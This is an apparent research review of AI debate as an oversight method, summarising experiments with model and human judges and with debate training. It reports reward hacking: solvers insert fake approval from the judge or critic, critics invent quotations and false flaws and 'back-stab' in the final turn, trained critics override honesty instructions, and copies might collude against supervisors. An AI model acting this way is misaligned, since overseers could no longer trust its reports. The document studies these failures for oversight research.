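For essays and plans, where a vote isn't possible, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing debate with a simpler arrangement in which several copies of a model write independent drafts and another copy reads them all and writes the final version, without any back-and-forth. In *Debate or Vote*, copies of Qwen debated summaries of news articles, and a standard measure of the summaries' overlap with reference summaries hardly changed between rounds.

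Debate might help more when the copies know different things, as Qian suggested. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving each copy only part of the evidence. Debate beat a vote that used less compute, but it was right less often than random guessing among the four options. The copies have to share and combine their different facts to benefit from them.

Even when votes can be counted, the reasons behind them may matter more. If four of five chats end in a recommendation for the variable mortgage but the fifth contains a warning that the household couldn't afford the payments if rates rose, the household should check that warning before going with the majority.

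## Does a judge decide better after hearing both sides?

Debaters propose answers, bring up facts and attack each other's reasoning, and a judge may decide better because of the answers or the facts alone. Early experiments kept most of the facts from the judge. Later ones showed the judge everything the debaters could see, which makes it easier to tell whether the arguments themselves help.

### Stories the judge hadn't read

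*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Writers who had read a story argued, in at most 500 characters, for one of two answers to a question about it. They also picked one to three short quotations as evidence. The judges, 194 online workers, could open the story but had only 90 seconds to choose an answer, which was too little time to read it. For some questions they had only the story, for others they also saw the quotations for both answers, and for the rest they saw the quotations and the arguments.

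Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no difference.

The writers had worked separately, so their arguments didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was the problem by hiring writers to attack each argument. They also kept only the better half of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgement. With quotations but no arguments, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong about 17% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counterarguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference could be due to chance,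 but the results show no benefit from the arguments. Poor writing doesn't explain this, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for the right answers higher than those for the wrong ones.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with judges who saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalls that the group hired half of New York University's debate team. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. They were also better calibrated after debates, meaning the probabilities they gave were closer to how often they were right.

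In a 2024 paper, Akbir Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with language models. The judges again couldn't see the stories. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, up from 48% with no help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60%. Human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, for instance by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that a GPT-4 judge rated most convincing. Judges were more accurate when the debaters on both sides were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. This is probably the best evidence so far for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a debater can expose a lie by quoting from the story.

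It is unclear how much of this improvement came from argument. A lone adviser in these experiments can quote the story too, but an adviser defending a wrong answer will leave out the passage that shows it is wrong, and an opponent will quote it. In the mortgage example, an adviser who favours the variable loan might quote the clause with the low starting rate, and an opponent would add the clause about the early repayment charge. The judge would then decide better even without reading either argument. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in the 2023 experiment might therefore come from a better selection of quotations.

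Only the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues separated the effect of quotations from that of arguments, and all of the benefit came from the quotations. However, its judges were short of time, and neither side had responded to the other's arguments. A better test would give one group of judges a long debate and a second group only the quotations from it.

Help with finding the right passage is still useful, because a person supervising an AI system may not have time to read a long contract or a large program. But a supervisor may also have all the facts and be unable to follow the reasoning, and we can learn little about that case from experiments with hidden evidence.

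### Judges who can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debates between models with weaker models as judges. Some questions were about texts hidden from the judge, while others covered maths, programming, logic and images, and on these the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser, when that adviser had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate also made judges more accurate than working alone when the text was hidden, but the results were mixed when no evidence was hidden. Carro and colleagues note that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In an attempt to repeat this work, more persuasive debaters no longer made judges more accurate when the debaters' only advantage was better reasoning.

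In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research reported mostly negative results for debate on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Their debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and the judges were smaller models from the same families. The researchers did not assign the debaters answers. In half the conditions, two debaters each defended their own solution, and in the other half, one defended a solution while the other criticised it. The judge could decide that both debaters were right or both were wrong.

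Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw only the proposed solutions. On the programming tasks, reading a debate between two GPT-5-mini debaters changed 21% of verdicts compared with seeing the solutions alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Out of 1,000 verdicts, that is about 160 made worse and at most 50 made better.

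Most of the drop in accuracy came from cases where both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, the GPT-5 judge got 62% of these right when each debater had defended its solution separately and 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident debaters who answer each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right. The experiments with hidden stories could not have revealed this problem, because one of the two answers was always correct.

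Both GPT-5 debaters solved the programming task in 82% of the rounds, so cases with two wrong solutions were fairly rare, but a supervisor most needs a warning when all the AI systems are wrong. The judges were also very small models, and the one condition that favoured debate used better speeches. When GPT-5-mini wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one, the judge's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 72.6% to 80.1% after an exchange with a critic, and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% after a consultancy.

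### When a critic helps

The same two researchers, now with Naman Goyal, got much better results with stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, a model solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. The adviser defends its own solution, so it never has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

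The judge's score is called macro-F1. For the label "correct", let *P* be the share of solutions with that label that really are correct, and *R* the share of correct solutions that get the label. The F1 score for that label is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the label "incorrect". It penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%.

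The table includes maths results that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added in June. All scores are macro-F1 in percent:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
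| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The May paper covers the five pairings on puzzles and code. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairings and made no measurable difference for the other two. When the judge had a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The gains on the puzzles are impressive because the judges could solve few of them alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

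In maths, debate beat consultancy for two of the three pairings, but consultancy is a poor comparison because hearing a solution defended made all three judges worse than seeing the solution alone. They agreed with wrong solutions more often. Compared with seeing the solution alone, debate's gain for the larger Qwen models shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.9, and the gain for gpt-oss disappears. On puzzles and code, debate still gains 15 to 19 points over the solution alone for the three successful pairings.

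A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it can favour debate even when judges are guessing. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. A judge who approves a random 50% of them gets a macro-F1 of 50%, while one who approves a random 90% gets about 40%. If consultancy makes judges approve more solutions, debate will look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect accounts for about one of the 14 points for the larger Qwen models on code. They also reported that in the five cases where debate helped, it raised plain accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 points over consultancy, so the benefit is real but smaller than macro-F1 suggests.

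The May paper gives two conditions to explain why debate worked in some pairings and not in others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two for which debate failed, so that ability alone isn't enough for debate to work. In the failed pairings, the critic had little or no advantage in checking over a judge who had seen only the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was 0.7 points better.

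The researchers tested the second condition by reviewing transcripts of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did this in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did it in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the range was 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. The critic's opinion apparently led these judges to stop checking.

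The update in June casts some doubt on how much the better judges were checking the solutions themselves. The judge for the larger Qwen models had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right (roughly, it labelled 87.5% of cases correctly), but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably simply accepting the critic's verdict, even though they were prompted to check the solution for themselves.

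If so, the judges improved mainly by deferring to a better-informed model. This helps catch wrong solutions when the critic is honest, but it gives no protection against a deceptive critic, which is the danger that debate was supposed to address. The researcher who objected to macro-F1 similarly complained that without opposing incentives, this was closer to an improved grading procedure than to debate.

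The May paper notes that five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they can support a hypothesis. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Still, the conditions fit the failures in February, when the judges were as small as the weakest judge in the May paper, and anyone who wants to use a critic can measure both conditions beforehand.

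### Whether replies add anything

Replies had almost no effect in these experiments, although in the theory of debate they matter most, because they narrow a dispute down to a claim that the judge can check. Among the successful pairings in the May paper, judges who read one critique and judges who read the whole debate gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges who could not see the story were as accurate after one turn as after two.

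This may be because the replies didn't narrow the dispute. A debater who has already pointed out that a program fails on a certain input can only repeat or defend the point, and the judge can run through that input after the first critique. The payments example needed ten rounds because each reply cut the remaining dispute in half. None of these experiments required the debaters to narrow the dispute in that way.

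Replies may matter more when a model has an incentive to fool the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tests this without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model scores how convincing the solution is after each exchange. The researchers then calculate what would happen if the model submitted the most convincing of several solutions. If it draws ten of the 50 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the most convincing, the solution ranked *r* (where 50 is the most convincing) comes out with probability

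(*r* / 50)¹⁰ − ((*r* − 1) / 50)¹⁰.

The model then has an 18% chance of picking the top solution, compared with 2% if it picked at random. This selection makes the submitted solution more likely to be correct if the judge is good at spotting correct solutions, but if the judge has exploitable weaknesses, it favors solutions that exploit them.

On programming problems with no critic, selecting solutions more strongly made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic stopped the decline in accuracy, and adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further. Replies also helped on visual puzzles but made results worse on formal mathematical proofs, where giving the model more room to think worked better than debate. Picking the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on average, so an ordinary critic seems to provide most of the benefit.

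The experiment covers only 28 problems, and generating the text for one of them cost about $500. To save money, the researchers didn't let the critic think privately before it wrote. The critic often raised several objections and withdrew them before it found a real error, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic that could think first might do better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the extra reply also helped a deliberately weakened judge in an experiment where the debaters were learning from its verdicts.

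### Working towards agreement instead

If argument misleads weak judges, the debaters could try to settle the question between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow this idea from human mediation. Two models first answer a difficult exam question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

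They tested the method on 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. Averaged over all the conditions, the judges' accuracy was:

| Help for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate, with no changes of position | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't see each other's work | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

Judges did better with the debates than with no help, but guessing at random between the two answers would have been right half the time. So on average the judges seem to have learned nothing from the arguments, and they did better when the advisers never engaged with each other.

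The collaborative method did best, but largely because it left the judge little to decide. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, so the judge's accuracy was close to the rate at which the models agreed on the right answer. A judge who always believed the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the collaborative method. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the method averaged 56.5%, less than the 59.3% from two independent advisers, but with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 it reached 67.6%, compared with 54.6% from independent advisers.

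If both models agree on a wrong answer, the judge has no sign that it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer. They also found that debate did slightly better than collaboration when the judge was GPT-4, a stronger model than their other judges. Collaboration therefore suits a judge that is too weak to follow an argument but can trust both models. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where the judge can't trust them.

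### What else sways a judge

Judges respond to features of a debate that are unrelated to who is right. Model judges tend to favour the second speaker when that speaker can see what the first wrote. Carro and colleagues therefore had both sides write at the same time and showed each debate in both orders. Elasky and colleagues also had both sides write simultaneously but always put the critic's speech last, so a preference for the last speaker could partly explain why the judges readily followed the critic.

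The length of an argument can also sway the judge. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge preferred longer text, so a critic with no word limit quickly learned to win by writing at length. A limit of 100 or 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

In the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges were more often confidently wrong when they had read arguments, but only under a payment scheme that did little to discourage guessing. When the researchers changed the scheme so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments. The harm from persuasive text may therefore depend partly on whether judges feel they have to pick a side.

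In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts, and five people rated each anonymised debate. They gave the model higher scores than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but similar scores for evidence and originality. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 debaters, so its more polished delivery seems to have earned it few extra wins. Raters' own opinions also tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether that side was a person or the model. The debates had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the raters moved closer to the truth.

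### Questions without an answer key

All the accuracy figures above come from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. But people would most like help with questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a research plan is good. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* raises the concern that a model judge may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments on such questions than in maths.

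The May paper's first condition, that the critic is better than its judge, is also hard to check on such questions because measuring this requires known answers. The critic's individual objections could still be useful. A critic might notice that an experiment changes two things at once, and a judge who had missed this could quickly confirm it. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break a vague judgement into small claims of this kind, but have so far tested it only on code, puzzles and maths.

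## Does training models to debate make them more truthful?

In most of the experiments with judges, the debaters and critics were only prompted to argue and were not rewarded for winning. The 2018 theory is about models trained with a reward for winning, which should teach them to find an opponent's errors and avoid making their own. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, suspect that many safety researchers know of AI debate without realising that it was originally proposed as a training method.

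Debate training uses the judge's verdicts as the reward, so nobody needs to know the right answer, whereas self-debate reinforcement learning rewards answers that match an answer key. Debate training succeeds if the model's first answer, the only part users would normally see, is right more often.

The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When the reward is a judge's approval, the model can earn it by writing wrong solutions that look right, which is one form of judge hacking.

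*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows that training a model to win a judge's approval can raise its approval rate while lowering its accuracy, even without an opponent. Small models solved school maths problems and earned a reward when a fixed judge approved their solutions. In one problem, the solver correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. In one pairing of solver and judge, 150 steps of training raised the share of solutions that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, while the solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger solver's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no clear gain for the smaller one.

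### Early training on hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. Two copies of a model each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and each copy received a higher reward the further it moved the judge towards its answer. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using questions with known answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions but without seeing the arguments, stayed at about 67%.

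The first judge clearly benefited more from the arguments, but its accuracy didn't depend much on how skilled the debaters were, so most of the gain may have come from its own training. When one debater was stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which one had the right answer.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against a fixed judge. At each turn, they sampled two possible speeches, played out the rest of the debate after each, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Training a single model to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

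By the end of training, the debaters were also quoting almost twice as many words from the story. The advisers tended to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the judge they had trained on also did well with a different judge, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for advisers was only 0.51. Having an opponent therefore seems to discourage tricks that work on only one judge.

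A second adviser seems to have helped the judge more than the debaters' replies to each other did. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one adviser, 75% with two advisers who never saw each other's speeches, and 77% after a debate.

Neither experiment could show whether debate makes a model more truthful, because the researchers assigned each model an answer to defend. Half of the time that answer was wrong, and the training still rewarded the model for defending it. Testing the model's own answers requires letting it choose which answer to defend.

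### A solver and a critic trained together

The most thorough test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem. The critic had at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, to argue that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged whether the final answer was correct.

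The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share, so if the solver won six of the eight votes, it would earn 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that but soon passed it.

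For comparison, they also trained one solver without a critic and another that was rewarded for matching the true answers. The second solver's performance is a rough upper limit on how well a solver could do when trained on a judge's verdicts.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% |

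Adding the critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. This percentage is rough, because it divides one small difference by another and the upper limit comes from a single run. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really the higher one. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, since they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

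Kenton, Janzer and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy soon began to fall, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its highest point. Somebody training a model on questions without an answer key would see only the rising approval and wouldn't know when to stop. Only someone with the answers could have picked out the 72.6% peak, so in practice the lone solver would probably end up lower. Training with a critic is slower, partly because only half of each batch trains the solver.

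To track judge hacking, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. If *TP* is the number of right solutions that the judge approves, *FN* the number of right ones it rejects, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects and *FP* the number of wrong ones it approves, the coefficient is

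(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves all 70 and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.76. If the solver learns to get the judge to approve 20 wrong solutions instead of 10, the coefficient drops to 0.51. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the solver trained alone and stayed high for much longer when it trained with a critic.

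### What the models learned

The lone solver learned to write approving comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many orders are possible for the remaining typing. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come next. The correct answer is 704, since letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive later. The solver then added that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name from the prompts, and the judge approved.

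A trick like this works on any problem, unlike a mathematical technique. The researchers suggest this is why models can learn to fool a judge more easily than to solve new problems.

Solvers trained against a critic didn't develop this habit, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critics sometimes helped as the theory predicts. In one case, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming a certain limit could be reached. The critic explained in under 100 words that no real numbers reach it, and after checking at length, the judge ruled against the solver.

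The rewards also overrode the models' instructions. The researchers told one critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved the same way as a critic told to attack. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. It learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This is encouraging, but a lone solver also learned to ignore the instruction, so the result can't be attributed to debate. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to unlearn than a deceptive habit acquired in training.

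It isn't clear whether the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that training against a critic that never changed worked no better than training without one, and they concluded that the solver and critic have to learn together. Arcadia Alignment's experiment selected from existing text instead of training a model, and a more damaging critic added almost nothing. The results may differ because a fixed critic has fixed blind spots, which a solver can discover over a long training run but not by choosing among 50 existing solutions.

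### Weaker judges and longer debates

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. A solver trained without a critic learned to fool this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the solver answer the critique slowed it further. With this extra turn, the solver became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts stayed accurate without it.

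This is some of the best evidence that a longer debate can make up for a weaker judge. The transcripts are less reassuring, because the critics invented quotations from the solutions and falsely accused the solvers of misreading the problem. The solvers replied in capital letters with accusations of their own. The judge still paid closer attention to the mathematics after a reply, perhaps because the reply exposed the critic's false claims.

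The researchers say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it is judging. Wang trained models without a critic to test whether this gap matters or only the judge's own ability. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings, and the gap had no clear effect. However, only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it could solve about as many problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than their solvers.

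### Critics that learned to mislead

The DeepMind experiment depended on the word limit to succeed. In preliminary runs without one, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, and the researchers report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. This makes sense, because a solver that loses whether it is right or wrong has nothing to learn from. The researchers think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players.

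Even in the successful runs, however, the limit didn't stop the critics from using bold type and capitals or claiming catastrophic flaws that weren't there.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on competition maths, usually with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, the solver and critic each had two turns, and the critic went last. The solver's accuracy rose during training and ended up between the accuracies of two solvers trained without a critic, one on the judge's verdicts and the other on the true answers. But after the first 50 steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

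The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, they also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The researchers call this a "back-stab". The critics took longer to sway a stronger judge, but they learned the same behaviour.

The solver probably kept improving while the judge got worse because its training depends on relative rewards. The solver makes eight attempts at each problem, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the average of the eight. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the critic's objections lead the judge to approve only 15% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.10. Right solutions average 0.05 above it and wrong ones 0.05 below, so the update still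 favours right solutions, even though the judge rejects most of them. The solver stops learning only when the critic gets the judge to reject so many solutions that this difference disappears, which may have happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve and judge most of the problems in its dataset before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model still had plenty to learn about solving and criticising, so it could raise its reward by getting better at the task.

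This is plausible, but the word limit may matter at least as much. The Qwen critics could write several times as much as the Gemini critics, and the Gemini critics also dominated when they had no length limit. The two studies also used different models and judges, and the Qwen results come from a single run of each set-up, so nobody can yet separate these explanations. Wells and colleagues attribute the critics' behaviour to the rules of the game, which always rewarded the critic for attacking and let it speak last. They suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Carro and colleagues still list preventing this kind of exploitation as an open challenge.

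Debate rules that are better in theory may also fail in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on the prover-estimator protocol, the proposed remedy for obfuscated arguments, using questions about stories. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and the prover received at most 20 updates, so this is weak evidence against the protocol itself.

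### An honest solver and a dishonest critic

The DeepMind researchers accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic's job is to challenge the solver's first answer as hard as it can. On this view, a dishonest critic does no harm as long as the solver's answers improve.

The solver and the critic are the same model, so the training that teaches it to solve problems correctly also rewards it for inventing flaws in solutions. The researchers worry that a model rewarded for small deceptions may become more willing to deceive in general, and they hope debate will prevent this by catching such behaviour in the solver. The same worry applies to rewarding the critic for bluffing, but neither study tested whether this makes the model more deceptive in its other work. Training two separate models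 would reduce the risk but take twice as much memory.

Accuracy is also a narrow measure of truthfulness, because both studies checked only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. That makes judging harder too, since a false step no longer settles whether the answer is wrong, as it did in the original theory, and the judge may have to solve the whole problem.

### Beyond maths problems

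These accuracy gains come from problems whose answers a program can check. Nobody has shown that debate training would improve a model's advice on a research plan or a mortgage, where there is no answer key to measure improvement against. The DeepMind researchers suggest using a more capable model, kept out of the training, in place of an answer key. That would detect tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors that both models share.

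The judges were models, too. A person might be less swayed by capital letters than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, or more easily misled by a confident expert, and no experiment has trained debaters on human verdicts. The researchers expect people to design the rules and audit the results while existing AI systems judge the next generation. If so, the gap between judge and debater may stay fairly small. In their main experiment, the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems and the trained solver 74.7%. The gap between a person and a system far more capable in every subject would be much larger.

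Debate training also relies on both players trying to win. If a model were already disposed to deceive its supervisors, two copies of it could cooperate, with the critic deliberately not reporting the solver's errors. The researchers therefore propose starting the training before a model is likely to cooperate in this way. Their experiments don't show whether the model would stay honest as it became more capable.

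## Do people judge facts better after reading two models argue?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help people, but most recent experiments have used models as judges. The best earlier result with human judges comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which Khan and colleagues let the debaters see text that was hidden from the judges. People were ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text and tested whether debate corrects people who start out wrong.

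### A test on little-known facts

The study used 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. Each question offered one true and one false statement. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether humans have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then gave up on the idea. Someone who thinks no such aircraft exist will tend to choose the second statement.

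The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others at random so that about half of those remaining held the right general belief. Each person answered one specific question, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Most then answered the question again. The last two groups in the table below later discussed the question, but the table shows their answers from before the discussion.

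| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The paper's main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). But guessing would give 50%, and with 92 people the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so this group's results alone don't show that people who have read a debate do better than guessing.

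The low starting point also inflates the gain. When a group has more wrong answers than right ones, even random changes of mind raise its score. If the 23 people who changed their answers had been chosen at random from the group, about 14 would have switched to the right answer and 9 to the wrong one, a net gain of about four. The actual net gain was 15, so the starting point explains only part of it.

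Combining all three groups that read a debate gives a better estimate. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. The gain is about 10 points instead of 16, but the combined group started close to 50% and its final score has a margin of error of only about five points. Reading a debate therefore helped people modestly.

### Did debate beat a single adviser?

Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly after debate and didn't rise after consultancy. They don't report a direct test of the two with human judges, so this doesn't establish that debate is better. The gap in final accuracy between the first two groups in the table was 8.9 points (95% confidence interval about −6 to +24). When all 324 people who read a debate are included, the gap is 9.9 points (about −2 to +22). Debate was probably better, but the consultancy group of 80 people was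 too small to be sure.

Among people who started with the wrong answer, 16 of 39 (41%) switched to the right one after consultancy, compared with 58 of 167 (35%) after a debate. Among those who started with the right answer, 18 of 41 (44%) gave it up after consultancy, compared with 25 of 157 (16%) after a debate. So the opposing model seems to have been useful mainly for stopping people from being talked out of correct answers.

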